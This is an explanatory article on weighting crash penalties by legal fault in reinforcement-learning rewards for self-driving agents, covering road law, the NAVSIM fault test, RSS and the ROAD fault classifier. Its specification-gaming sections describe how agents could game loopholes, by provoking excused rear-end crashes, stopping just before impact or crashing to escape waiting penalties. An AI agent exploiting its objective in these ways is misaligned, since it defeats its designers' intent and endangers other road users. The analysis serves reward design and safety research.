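# Legal fault in reinforcement-learning rewards for driving, and how agents game collision penalties

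## Collisions, legal fault and rewards: the background

Engineers train some self-driving software by reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, tries actions (usually in a simulator) and receives a numerical reward after each one. Training shifts the agent towards whatever behaviour brings the largest total reward. Reward schemes for driving usually subtract points for a collision, and the simplest subtract the same amount whether the agent ran into a parked car or another driver ran into the agent. Some designers instead scale or waive the penalty according to who was responsible, an idea borrowed from road law, where fault helps to decide who pays for a crash. Legal fault is a judgment about what a careful driver would have done, and a formula that approximates it may waive the penalty for crashes in which a court would find the agent at fault.

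### How a driving agent learns

At each moment, a driving agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which it chooses. In *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025), the state consists of the car's speed and heading, its distance from each edge of the road, two points on the route ahead, and the positions and relative speeds of up to eight nearby vehicles and four pedestrians or cyclists. The action is a target speed, a sideways shift and a time in which to complete the move. Conventional controllers then work the steering and the accelerator.

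The reward function is the formula that gives the agent its number for what happens at each step. Training does not maximise the next number alone. It maximises the expected discounted return, the sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ, the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99 and ten decisions a second, a loss of 10 points five seconds away weighs about 6 points now, and the same loss twenty seconds away only about 1.3. An agent can therefore give up a little progress at the junction to avoid a likely crash a few seconds later, but it gives up less for a crash further off.

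Li and Okhrin trained their agent in the simulator MetaDrive, on traffic recordings from six US cities. Their reward has the usual ingredients:

| What happens | Reward |
|---|---|
| Speed | Highest at the desired speed, zero at a standstill, negative in the wrong direction |
| Progress | Grows with the distance covered along the route |
| Comfort | A penalty that grows with jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes |
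| Arrival at the destination | +25 |
| Leaving the road | −15 |
| Collision with a vehicle | −10 |
| Collision with a pedestrian or cyclist | −15 |

A collision ends the drive, so an agent that hits a car loses more than the 10 points in the table. It also forgoes any further progress and the 25 points for arriving. The penalty for leaving the road is larger than the penalty for hitting a car. If another driver swerves into the agent's lane and the only escape is over the verge, these end-of-drive rewards on their own favour the collision. Li and Okhrin also constrain the agent with a separate risk cost, computed from the probability of a collision and the harm it would do, which may lead the agent to leave the road instead. The −10 depends on what the agent hit, not on who caused the crash.

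This slightly refines the uniform crash penalty, which is a fixed negative number x if there is a collision and zero otherwise. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the uniform penalty as the simplest safety term in use. They object that it penalizes a minor bump at low speed as much as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. They also find x hard to interpret, since its effect depends on the size of every other term in the reward.

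One common fix is to make the collision penalty increase with speed. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask et al. (2026) set the penalty for hitting another vehicle at −C(1 + 0.1v), where v is the agent's speed in metres per second and C is drawn at random between 0 and 1 for each agent. An agent with a C of 0.5 that hits a car at 10 m/s loses 1 point, as much as it earns by reaching four waypoints. If an agent's C is 0.5 or above, a crash also ends its drive.

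Other designers let the drive continue after a crash. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025), for example, gave +1 for reaching the goal and −0.75 for each collision. Ignoring discounting, an agent that hits one car on its way to the goal still scores 0.25 more than an agent that never moves. Judging the size of a crash penalty therefore requires knowing what the agent gains by driving and what it loses when the drive stops.

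### Fault in road law

Road law varies between countries and states, but common-law negligence cases generally involve a similar series of questions. The first concerns the duty of care that every driver owes to other road users. California's standard civil jury instruction, *CACI No. 700. Basic Standard of Care* (Judicial Council of California, 2025), defines this duty as reasonable care. Drivers must keep a lookout for pedestrians, obstacles and other vehicles, and must control their speed and movement. A driver who fails to use reasonable care breaches the duty and is negligent. The standard is what a reasonably careful person would do in the same circumstances, so a speed that is careful on a dry morning can be negligent in fog.

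A negligent person has to pay damages only if the negligence caused harm. Jurors using the verdict form in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. VF-401. Negligence* (2025) first decide whether the defendant was negligent. If they answer yes, they then decide whether that negligence was a substantial factor in causing the harm.

Often both drivers in a collision are careless. Under the older doctrine of contributory negligence, an injured person whose own carelessness had contributed to the harm recovered nothing. In 1975, California's Supreme Court replaced that rule with comparative negligence, which reduces the injured person's damages by that person's percentage of responsibility (Judicial Council of California, *CACI No. 405. Comparative Fault of Plaintiff*, 2026). A claimant with losses of $100,000 and 30% of the responsibility would recover $70,000 under the newer rule and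 nothing under the older one. Reward designers use the same kind of number to weight crash penalties. If an agent's share of responsibility for a collision is 0.3, a penalty of −10 becomes −3.

Rear-end collisions carry a rebuttable presumption that the rear driver was negligent. A driver must keep a safe distance from the car ahead, so the New York courts held in *Radosta v Caronia* that hitting a stopped or stopping vehicle from behind establishes negligence unless the rear driver offers an innocent explanation. New York Civil Practice (2025), a legal blog, quotes a July 2025 ruling that gives as examples a mechanical failure, a sudden stop by the vehicle ahead, and an unavoidable skid on a wet road. Florida applies a similar presumption, but a jury there may still assign part of the fault to a front driver who stopped without good reason.

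A driver who has priority must still take care. Under the Judicial Council of California's jury instruction *CACI No. 701. Definition of Right-of-Way* (2023), even a person with the right of way must use reasonable care, and California courts have held that ordinary care can include swerving as well as braking. In Britain, the rules in The Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* never give anyone the right of way, and drivers should give way whenever that can help to avoid an incident. *Generating Socially Acceptable Perturbations for Efficient Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) lists a similar duty among the principles of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas that define safe distances and who is to blame when vehicles break them. Under this principle, a driver who can avoid an accident without causing another one must do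 so.

### Involvement, cause, rule-breaking and liability

People who talk about "fault" in a crash may mean any of four facts about a driver, and the four can come apart.

| What the driver did | Involved in a collision? | Caused it? | Broke a traffic rule? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waited at a red light; another car hit the driver's car from behind | Yes | No | No | No |
| Drove carefully with a broken brake light; an oncoming car crossed the centre line | Yes | No | Yes | No |
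| Had a green light, saw a car running the red in time to brake, and did not brake | Yes | In part | Not a signal rule | Probably in part |
| Cut across a lane; the car there swerved into a barrier without touching the driver's car | No contact | Yes | Yes | Probably |

Involvement is the easiest to compute. Cornelisse and colleagues record a collision whenever the outlines of two vehicles touch. This test identifies the first three cases in the table but misses the last.

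Rule-breaking does not always amount to negligence in law, but it is a tempting substitute because it is also fairly easy to compute. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 418. Presumption of Negligence per se* (2025), breaking a traffic law establishes negligence only if the violation was a substantial factor in the harm and the driver had no valid excuse. In a 1980 case, a California court declined to hold motorists negligent for a technical breach of a pedestrian's right of way, because the motorists had driven reasonably and the pedestrian had not taken due care. Obeying the law also does not prove that a driver took care.

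Liability, the legal obligation to pay, can fall on someone who was not driving. For example, an employer may have to pay for the share of fault that a jury assigns to an employee.

In this field, a collision is at-fault if a stated rule attributes it to the agent, though a court might decide differently. Some designers write a fault rule by hand, based on positions, speeds and lanes, and there are several competing formulas. Others train a fault classifier, a model that estimates whether, or to what degree, the agent was at fault.

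### Why designers add fault, and what they risk

The main argument for adding fault to the reward is that an agent learns little from punishment it could not have avoided, and may learn the wrong thing. Suppose one crossing in a hundred at a busy junction ends with another driver hitting the agent, however the agent drives. With a crash penalty of 10, the agent loses an average of 0.1 points per crossing. If the reward for making progress is smaller than that, the best policy is to stay put. Unavoidable crashes like this do occur in simulation. *Multi-Agent Vulnerability Discovery for Autonomous Driving with Hazard Arbitration Reward* (2021) gives the example of a car that suddenly changes lane and hits the vehicle under test, and treats such crashes as useless for improving the tested policy.

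It is less clear how often uniform penalties produce timid agents. *DriveMind* (2025) reports that an agent whose reward was −1 for a collision and 0 for everything else settled on a speed close to zero. This was probably because the agent earned nothing by moving, rather than because the penalty ignored fault. Cornelisse and colleagues also penalised every contact equally, but on 10,000 unseen scenes, 99.81% of their agents reached their goal and 0.44% collided. These agents trained by self-play, with copies of one policy driving the cars around them, so the other drivers improved along with the learner. An agent that trains among persistently careless drivers would have more reason to drive timidly.

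Some researchers instead want to teach the agent the actual rules. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *GIFT Associate Professor Songan Zhang's Team Publishes Paper* (2026) describes the problem as driving rewards that often fail to capture traffic responsibility or comply with regulations.

A fault test may leave an agent with little reason to avoid the collisions it excuses. Suppose a fault rule copies the legal presumption against the rear driver but leaves out the rebuttal. An agent that has almost missed its turn can then brake hard in front of a close follower and receive no penalty if the follower hits it. Similarly, a rule based only on traffic signals does not penalize an agent for driving through a green light into a car that it had time to avoid. Jurors could weigh the sudden stop or the failure to brake because the standard of reasonable care is open-ended, whereas a fixed rule covers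 only the cases its author thought of.

One way to limit the harm is to penalize every collision and add a separate penalty based on fault. The reward for Gran Turismo Sophy, an agent that races cars in a video game, does this. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) lists one penalty for any collision with another car and a more complex one designed to determine fault.

### Specification gaming

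Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, is scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designer did not intend. An agent does this when it brakes in front of following vehicles because the resulting crash carries no penalty. The agent need not want to cheat, because training strengthens whatever behavior scores well, and the score does not include the designer's unstated intentions.

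Sometimes the reward itself is flawed. Abouelazm and colleagues point out that an agent rewarded for speed or distance can collect points while driving away from its destination. They also take an example from *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox and colleagues, 2021), an earlier critique of such formulas. A stationary obstacle blocks the road, and the agent loses points for every moment it fails to make progress. Suppose it loses 0.1 points a step and the discount factor is 0.99. Waiting for ever then loses it 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10 points. If the penalty for a crash is 5 points and the crash ends the drive, the agent does better by crashing. A crash penalty above 10 points would remove the incentive in this example.

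Even with a reasonable reward, an agent can learn bad driving if the simulated traffic is unrealistic. Many driving benchmarks fill the road with cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets each car's acceleration from its speed, its desired speed and the gap to the car ahead. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* that a policy trained against this one traffic model can learn to exploit its quirks. For instance, it might learn to cut in sharply because the simulated cars reliably make room.

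Their own experiments concern a related weakness in policies trained by self-play. On 1,000 busy scenes, one such policy scored 59.5 out of 100 when a self-play policy also controlled the other cars, and 46.7 when IDM controlled them. They conclude that self-play policies overfit to the opponents they trained with. The drop alone is weak evidence for this, because a rule-based planner that had not trained against either kind of traffic also fell, from 29.1 to 24.0. The relative losses are about 22% and 17%, so much of the self-play policy's drop may reflect harder traffic.

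The two flaws need different repairs, and one way to tell them apart is to ask whether the same behaviour would still score well on a real road. Suppose an agent brakes sharply in front of a close follower. If it does so because simulated followers always stop in time, the behaviour would score badly in real traffic, and the designer needs better simulated drivers. If it does so because the reward does not penalise the crash, the designer needs to change the reward, since the incentive would remain even in perfectly realistic traffic.

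## Rules that decide who is at fault

A program that waives crash penalties needs a way to decide who was responsible. Several driving benchmarks from 2026 use a short geometric test from two older benchmarks, nuPlan and NAVSIM. The test resembles road law in places, but its designers mainly wanted to ignore crashes that the simulator itself causes.

*Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) presents nuPlan, which contains 1,282 hours of human driving from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. The software under test controls one car in a recorded scene. The other cars either repeat their recorded movements or follow IDM, which lets them slow down for the car ahead. *NAVSIM* (2024) describes a procedure that takes less computation and uses part of the same recordings. The agent receives the opening moment of a real scene and produces a single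 four-second plan, and all other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the agent does.

A replayed car follows its recorded path and cannot brake for the agent. If the human driver in the recording pulled away from a junction promptly and the agent waits a second longer, the recorded car behind may drive into the agent, though a real driver would have waited too. Without a fault test, the benchmark would penalize a cautious plan because of a flaw in the simulation.

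### The nuPlan and NAVSIM test

*ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) presents the NAVSIM test as an ordered list and makes three changes to it, which the table below omits. The program checks only the first contact with each road user, and the first line that applies determines the verdict.

| Situation at first contact | Verdict on the agent |
|---|---|
| The agent's car is moving at 0.05 m/s or less | Not at fault |
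| The other party is moving at 0.05 m/s or less | At fault |
| The other party's centre lies more than 150° from the agent's heading, seen from the agent's rear axle | Not at fault (contact from behind) |
| The front edge of the agent's car touches the other party | At fault |
| Any other contact, meaning one from the side | At fault only if the agent's car straddles lanes or has a corner off the drivable area |

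The speed threshold is five centimetres a second, so a car still creeping counts as moving. The 150° angle leaves a 60° wedge behind the agent's car. In a typical rear-end crash, the centre of the following car is about 3.3 m behind the agent's rear axle, where the wedge extends about 1.9 m to either side. Almost any car that hits the rear bumper is therefore inside the wedge, even if the two cars barely overlap. Autoware Foundation's *epdms metrics*, which documents an open-source implementation, lists the same two thresholds.

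The last line covers lane changes. An agent is at fault for a side contact if its car is straddling lanes, as it would be halfway through a lane change, but not if it is keeping to its lane. A car straddles lanes if its corners lie in more than one lane and no single lane contains all four.

NAVSIM turns the verdict into a number, NC, short for "no at-fault collision". An at-fault collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist gives 0, one with a static object such as a traffic cone gives 0.5, and every other outcome gives 1. nuPlan's collision term takes the same three values. NC then multiplies the rest of the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS), NAVSIM's overall mark for a plan:

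PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·C) / 12

DAC is 1 if the car stays on the drivable area and 0 if it does not. A factor like this, which multiplies the whole score, is called a gate. The bracket averages time to collision (TTC), progress along the route (EP) and comfort (C), each between 0 and 1. An otherwise perfect plan scores 1 with no collision, at most 0.5 if it hits a cone and 0 if it hits a cyclist.

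If another car rear-ends the agent, NC stays at 1. The TTC term may not fall either, since the Autoware Foundation's documentation also applies the 150° threshold to it. The plan can then score as high as one without a crash. This does little harm when the benchmark only grades finished software, but some researchers now train agents on PDMS itself.

### What the exemptions could excuse

The manoeuvres below would escape blame under this test. They are possibilities that follow from its wording, not behaviour that these benchmarks observed.

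The exemption for a stopped car depends only on its speed at the moment of contact. An agent could pull out of a side road in front of an approaching car, stop across the lane and be hit a tenth of a second later. The agent would be exempt, and if the same test were applied to the other car, that car would be at fault for hitting something stationary.

The exemption for contact from behind would excuse some reckless lane changes, as well as needless braking in front of a close follower. The program checks whether a car straddles lanes only after it has ruled out contact from behind. An agent that cuts into a small gap and has almost straightened up when the car behind hits its rear bumper is therefore not at fault, even if two of its wheels are still in the old lane.

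The rules give stranger results when the agent is reversing. It is at fault if it backs into a parked car, because that car is stationary, but not if it backs into a car rolling forward at walking pace, because that car's centre is in the rear wedge.

When the contact is from the side, an agent that stays in its lane has no duty to make room. It could speed up beside a merging lorry to close the gap, and the test would excuse the resulting scrape. It could also pass so close to a pedestrian crossing the road that the pedestrian walks into its door. Because only the first contact with each road user counts, after a light scrape of this kind the test would also excuse a harder collision with the same road user moments later.

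The test can also wrongly assign fault to the agent for a crash it could not avoid. If another car swerves in front of the agent or runs a red light across its path, and the agent's front bumper hits it, the agent is at fault however little time it had to react. Designers added fault to the reward to avoid penalising such crashes, but under this test the agent is cleared only if the contact is on its side or rear.

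According to *PlanWAM* (2026), NAVSIM's second version automatically gives the agent 1 for any part of the score on which the recorded human driver got 0 in the same scene, whatever the agent does. In a scene where the human's path counts as an at-fault collision, perhaps because of a misplaced bounding box, the agent could hit anything without losing points on NC. Such scenes should be rare in NAVSIM's original data, because its designers removed every scene in which the human scored below 0.8, and an at-fault collision caps the score at 0.5.

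### Stricter and looser versions

Theodoridis and colleagues wanted to know whether driving models react to a hazard that appears in their path, so they tightened the fault test in three places. Two of the changes concern side contact and reversing. A moving agent is now at fault for any side contact with a pedestrian or cyclist, and an agent that is reversing is no longer excused for being hit from behind.

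They also give collisions with static objects a score of 0 instead of 0.5. Under the original score, an agent that cannot stop in time may do better by hitting a cone, which scores up to 0.5, than by steering off the drivable area, which scores 0. The change removes that advantage, but it also means that an agent forced to hit a cone or a pedestrian scores 0 either way.

NAVSIM simulates the plan in steps of a tenth of a second, and a car at 10 m/s travels a metre in each step. Theodoridis and colleagues check for contact 100 times a second so that they don't miss a brief contact or mistake one type for another. Their version still excuses an agent that stops just before impact, and one that brakes for no reason and is hit from behind.

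Roboticists Liu, Shao and colleagues (2022) use a simpler definition in *REFINE*, a method for planning a car's path with safety guarantees. A vehicle is not at fault if it has stopped, or if it never collides with anything while moving. This is stricter than NAVSIM for a moving car, since even being hit from behind counts against it. The definition suits their planner, which only accepts plans in which the car comes to a stop without hitting anything. But it also means that a stopped car is never at fault, wherever it has stopped. Liu and colleagues mention a variant in which the car must also leave surrounding vehicles enough time to stop safely, which would rule out stopping across a lane just before impact. They chose the looser definition for simplicity.

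The choice between counting all collisions and counting only at-fault ones can reverse a ranking. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, applied NAVSIM's test to policies driving among replayed human traffic:

| Training | Any collision | At-fault collision |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Self-play, kept close to 10 minutes of human driving | 3.9% | 1.4% |
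| Self-play, kept close to 30 minutes of human driving | 2.0% | 0.7% |

The ten-minute policy collided more often than pure self-play but was at fault less often, although the reported margins of error for the at-fault rates overlap. It had excused collisions, in which it was not at fault, in 2.5% of scenes, compared with 0.6% for pure self-play. It may have driven more hesitantly, so that replayed cars ran into it from behind. It is unlikely to have learned to provoke excused crashes, because the training reward was −1 for every collision regardless of fault. If a designer had trained it on the at-fault rate, someone would have to look at the excused crashes to tell whether it had provoked them, because both explanations would produce similar figures.

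Distelzweig and colleagues limit the problem in another way: their benchmark score multiplies three conditions, which are no at-fault collision, no leaving the road, and reaching the goal. Any collision ends the drive, whoever caused it. An agent that provokes an excused crash before the goal therefore meets the first condition but fails the third, and scores 0. The fault test then has little effect on the total score, and an agent that is hit before the goal through no fault of its own also scores 0.

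The same idea also applies to the surrounding traffic. In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) test whether simulated cars respond sensibly when a self-driving car departs from the recording. They count a simulated car's collision with the self-driving car only if the simulated car's position and heading at first contact put it at fault. This simple rule works partly because they screened the 2,636 test scenes in advance. They removed cases in which the self-driving car actively hits a stationary or slow vehicle, and checked by hand that reasonable driving by the others could avoid the conflict. The situations an agent encounters in training are not screened this way, so it can learn to bring about cases that the rule gets wrong.

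### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) looks at how the vehicles came to be too close and what each did next, because a test of only the moment of contact would not distinguish a careful stop from a reckless one. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed RSS in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* while at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology. They point out that a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot guarantee that the cars around it will not hit it. They therefore aim for a car that never causes an accident, and offer RSS as a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care.

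The model starts with one car following another. The rear car should leave enough space that, if the front car suddenly brakes hard, the rear driver can react and stop in time. The minimum safe distance is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

or zero if this comes out negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear driver's response time, and a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time. The rear driver promises to brake at b_min or harder, and b_max is the hardest braking the rear driver has to expect from the front car. Take two cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration of 2 m/s², rear braking of 4 m/s² and front braking of 8 m/s²:

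| Term | What it measures | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| v_r·ρ | Travel at the original speed before the rear driver reacts | 10 m |
| ½·a·ρ² | Extra travel if the rear car was accelerating | 0.25 m |
| (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) | Rear car's braking distance from 21 m/s | 55.125 m |
| v_f² / (2·b_max) | Front car's braking distance, which is subtracted | 25 m |

The safe distance is 40.375 m, or about two seconds of driving, but it depends heavily on the assumed braking. If the rear car is assumed to brake at 8 m/s² instead of 4, the distance falls to 12.8 m. A car following at 20 m is therefore safe only if it is assumed to brake at the higher rate. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these numbers, and accept that they could differ between human and robotic drivers and between dry and icy roads.

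RSS defines a sideways safe distance in a similar way. A situation is dangerous only when two cars are too close both lengthways and sideways. The required response depends on which of the two distances became unsafe last. If one car was catching up with another in the same lane, the lengthways distance became unsafe last. The rear car must begin to brake within the response time, at b_min or harder, until the distance is safe again. The front car may brake too, but no harder than b_max. If two cars were side by side and one drifted across, the sideways distance became unsafe last, and the drifting car must stop its sideways movement.

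Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call these duties the proper response. A driver is responsible for a crash if they failed to respond properly once the danger began. If both drivers failed, both are responsible, and the definitions give no percentages for dividing the blame. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also prove that no collision occurs if every car responds properly, because a dangerous situation must come before any crash and the required responses always end the danger before contact.

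Others have checked the mathematics. Braun's *Minimum safe distance* (2018) corrected a small error in the original derivation of the distance formula. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof that cars obeying the lengthways rules do not collide, made with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that move continuously. Both results concern cars that behave as the model assumes, and neither addresses whether a court would agree about the blame.

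RSS also gives a car with a green light priority over one with a red light, but the driver with the green light must stop if a car is already stuck in the junction and there is room to stop. The distances are shorter for pedestrians. For a person standing in a residential street, a response time of 0.5 s and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s² give a margin of 50 cm. If a pedestrian steps out against a red light when the car is already too close to stop, the car is not responsible.

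The rule that a driver must avoid an avoidable accident applies once another driver has failed to respond properly. The model predicts that the other car will keep accelerating or braking at its current rate, and will stay still if it stops. It then searches for an evasive manoeuvre that prevents the collision and ends the danger, stays within set limits on braking and acceleration, and does not breach the agent's duties towards anyone else. If such a manoeuvre exists, the agent must take it.

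This rule changes the verdict on some of the manoeuvres that NAVSIM excuses. Suppose a tailgater has followed the agent too closely for several seconds and the road ahead is clear. Under RSS, the agent should speed up or move over if doing so would restore a safe gap. If it brakes hard instead, it shares responsibility for the crash. The four rules disagree about quite ordinary collisions:

| What the agent does | NAVSIM | ReactBench-AD | REFINE | RSS |
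|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulls out too close to a car with priority, then stops just before impact | Not at fault | Not at fault | Not at fault | At fault |
| Brakes hard without stopping; a tailgater hits it | Not at fault | Not at fault | At fault | At fault if it had a safe way to evade |
| Keeps reversing into a car that is rolling forward | Not at fault | At fault | At fault | At fault |
| Stays in its lane; a walking pedestrian touches its side | Not at fault | At fault | At fault | Depends on priority and distance |

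RSS is harder to exploit than a test based on the moment of contact, but an agent might still exploit its parameters. In the worked example, the agent could move into a lane 41 m ahead of another car and then brake at the full 8 m/s². This gap is safe under the formula, which uses a response time of half a second for the follower. A follower who takes 1.5 s to react would need about 73 m and could hit the agent. Under RSS, the follower would be at fault unless the agent had a way to evade. Using a longer response time in the formula would remove this opportunity, but it would also require larger gaps and slow traffic.

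### Blame as a what-if question

The duty to evade depends on a counterfactual: would the crash have happened if the agent had acted differently? Lawyers use a similar "but for" test of causation. In a simulator, a program can answer the question directly by returning to an earlier moment, changing the agent's action and running the scene again. One simple measure of blame is

blame = P(crash | what the agent did) − P(crash | the alternative)

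where P is the probability of a crash over many runs. If the agent's actual choice leads to a crash in 90% of runs and the alternative in 20%, its blame is 0.7. A designer could use this number as the agent's share of responsibility.

How much the agent is to blame depends on which alternative its driving is compared with. Suppose the agent drives through a green light at 20 m/s when another car runs the red and blocks the road 30 m ahead. With a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking of 8 m/s², the agent needs 35 m to stop, so it would crash even with emergency braking and has no blame under that comparison. At 15 m/s it would have stopped in less than 22 m, so it is fully to blame if the alternative is a slower approach. If the alternative is to take another route, the agent is to blame for nearly every crash it is in.

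Theodoridis and colleagues ran this kind of check on their own test scenes, calculating whether the car could have avoided the inserted obstacle by braking along its recorded path at a constant rate of up to 8 m/s². Collisions were unavoidable only when the obstacle was half a second ahead, in 22% of the scenes from one dataset and 28% from the other.

Whether a collision counts as unavoidable depends on what the car is assumed to have been able to do instead. If it could only brake, a car at a steady speed v can stop before a stationary obstacle τ seconds ahead when v is no more than 2bτ, where b is its braking rate. With b at 8 m/s² and half a second of warning, the limit is 8 m/s, or about 29 km/h. With a full second it is about 58 km/h, and no car in the test was going faster than 40 km/h, so braking could have prevented every collision with that much warning. Braking at 4 m/s² would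 halve the limits and make some of those collisions unavoidable. Adding a reaction time of half a second would make every collision with half a second of warning unavoidable. If swerving were also allowed, fewer collisions would count as unavoidable.

The designer must also decide what the other drivers do in the alternative scene. If they repeat their recorded movements, an agent that brakes earlier may avoid the car in front but be hit by the car behind. The program would then classify braking as useless. If the other drivers can react, the result depends on how well the simulation models them.

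When several drivers are careless, asking a separate what-if question about each one can produce blame shares that do not add up to 1. Suppose two cars merge into the same gap, and either could have prevented the crash by giving way. The formula above assigns full blame to each driver, so the shares total 2. If the crash could have been prevented only by both drivers acting carefully, changing one driver's action makes no difference, so each has a blame of 0.

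The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, avoids this. It starts with everyone driving carefully and switches the drivers to their actual behaviour one at a time. Each driver's share is how much their switch raises the probability of a crash, averaged over every possible order. In both examples the two drivers get half each. The method needs a lot of computation, since eight drivers give 256 combinations to simulate, and it still requires a definition of careful driving.

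That definition has the same role as the reasonable driver in law. If the designer compares the agent only with emergency braking, the agent is not blamed for approaching too fast, but comparing it with a very cautious driver may mean blaming it for keeping up with traffic. With a fault classifier, the designer does not have to write the standard by hand, but the classifier still learns one from its training examples.

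## Fault classifiers and the penalties they set

In *ROAD*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a fault classifier to set a driving agent's crash penalty. They first used a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images, to apply Chinese traffic regulations to pictures of simulated crashes. They then trained a smaller classifier on the resulting fault labels and used its output to scale the penalty while the agent trained.

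### From traffic law to a crash penalty

The researchers first had a language model extract, from each rule in the regulations that implement China's Road Traffic Safety Law, a driving scene, the standard that applies there, and the facts needed to decide who was responsible. For example, one standard for crossroads requires a car turning left to yield to oncoming traffic, and the facts needed are each car's direction and speed. These entries form a knowledge graph, a database of linked items, with 93 scenes, 92 standards and 93 entries on the facts needed.

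Labelling a crash then takes four steps:

1. The vision-language model identifies the scene from an image of the crash.
2. The program retrieves the matching standards and the facts they call for.
3. The vision-language model answers questions about those facts from the image.
4. A language model applies the standards to the answers and rates the agent's responsibility from 0 to 10.

Chen and colleagues separated examining the images from judging fault so that a detail the model made up would be less likely to affect the verdict. Relying on images is still a weakness, because a still picture of two cars in contact does not show how fast either was going. The rules can depend on speed, and the simulator has the exact figure.

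Running these steps after every crash in training would have cost too much. The researchers instead labelled 7,696 intersection crashes and 5,930 roundabout crashes in advance, sorting them into primary, shared and secondary responsibility. They trained a vision transformer, a type of neural network for images, to reproduce the labels. Its verdict sets the penalty:

crash penalty = λ × P × liability ratio

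Here P is the baseline penalty of −20, and λ is a scaling factor, which they set to 1.

| Agent's responsibility | Liability ratio | Crash penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | 1 | −20 |
| Shared | 0.5 | −10 |
| Secondary | 0 | 0 |

Secondary responsibility ordinarily means a smaller share of the blame. But an agent with 30% of the responsibility may receive no crash penalty, unlike a driver under comparative negligence.

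An agent in an excused crash still misses out on the 40 points for arriving. Chen and colleagues also list a fixed penalty of −20 for any drive that ends early, without saying whether a crash counts. If it does, the agent loses 20 points for a secondary crash and 40 for a primary one, so the classifier reduces the penalty for some crashes but never removes it.

The labelling steps gave the correct category for 79.21% of intersection crashes and 78.03% of roundabout crashes, compared with 63.37% and 68.61% for GPT-4o without the knowledge graph. The validation sets contained 101 intersection images and 223 roundabout images, and the two higher figures match 80 and 174 correct answers on them, so the test was probably quite small. Chen and colleagues do not say who supplied the correct answers. They show the small classifier's own accuracy only as training curves. Its validation loss at intersections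 rose in the later rounds, which can be a sign of overfitting, though they attribute the instability mainly to the small number of validation images.

A 20% error rate does less harm if the errors are random. Suppose the classifier confuses primary with secondary responsibility in a random fifth of cases. The average penalty is then 16 points for a primary crash and 4 for a secondary one, so the agent still has good reason to avoid primary crashes. But if the errors all fall on one recognisable kind of crash, such as side contact during a merge, the agent can learn that this kind carries no penalty.

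In that case the classifier also becomes less accurate as the agent improves. Once the agent has stopped having the at-fault crashes that bring a penalty, the only ones left are those that the classifier wrongly excuses. Chen and colleagues collected their labelled crashes before they trained the agent, so the classifier had no examples of the crashes that a trained agent has. (Sony also tried a fault classifier, for its racing agent Gran Turismo Sophy, and abandoned it.)

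### What the ROAD agents learned

Chen and colleagues trained their agents in the MetaDrive simulator with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. Half of the agents had the fault-weighted penalty and the other half lost 20 points for every crash, but the rest of the reward was the same. For each reward, they did five training runs of 1.8 million steps at intersections and five of 2.4 million steps at roundabouts.

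The published results give responsibility as a percentage of crashes. At intersections, agents with the uniform penalty had primary responsibility for 57.0% of their crashes, and agents with the fault-weighted penalty for 43.5%. This drop is hard to interpret because the percentage would also fall if the agent had the same number of crashes with primary responsibility and more excused ones. The last three rows of the table below therefore show each percentage multiplied by the crash rate, which gives responsibility as a share of all drives. The ROAD study does not include this calculation.

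| Share of all drives | Intersection, uniform | Intersection, fault-weighted | Roundabout, uniform | Roundabout, fault-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | 65.0% | 73.2% | 42.8% | 54.0% |
| Crashed | 35.0% | 26.8% | 56.8% | 45.6% |
| Crashed, primary responsibility | 20.0% | 11.7% | 32.1% | 23.2% |
| Crashed, shared responsibility | 3.1% | 1.3% | 7.9% | 5.2% |
| Crashed, secondary responsibility | 12.0% | 13.9% | 16.8% | 17.3% |

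Primary crashes fell by about 8 percentage points at intersections and 9 at roundabouts. Secondary crashes, which carried no crash penalty, rose by about 2 points at intersections and half a point at roundabouts. These are averages over five runs with no margins of error, so the smaller changes could be noise. Even the better agents crashed in more than a quarter of their drives.

The rise in secondary crashes probably does not mean that the agents became more careless, although waiving the penalty for those crashes would have given them some reason to. A drive ends at the first crash, so an agent that avoids a primary crash stays on the road longer, and other drivers have more chances to hit it. One rough correction is to leave out the drives that ended in a primary or shared crash. Of the remaining drives at intersections, 15.6% ended in a secondary crash under the uniform penalty and 15.9%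 under the fault-weighted one. At roundabouts, the figure fell from 28.0% to 24.1%.

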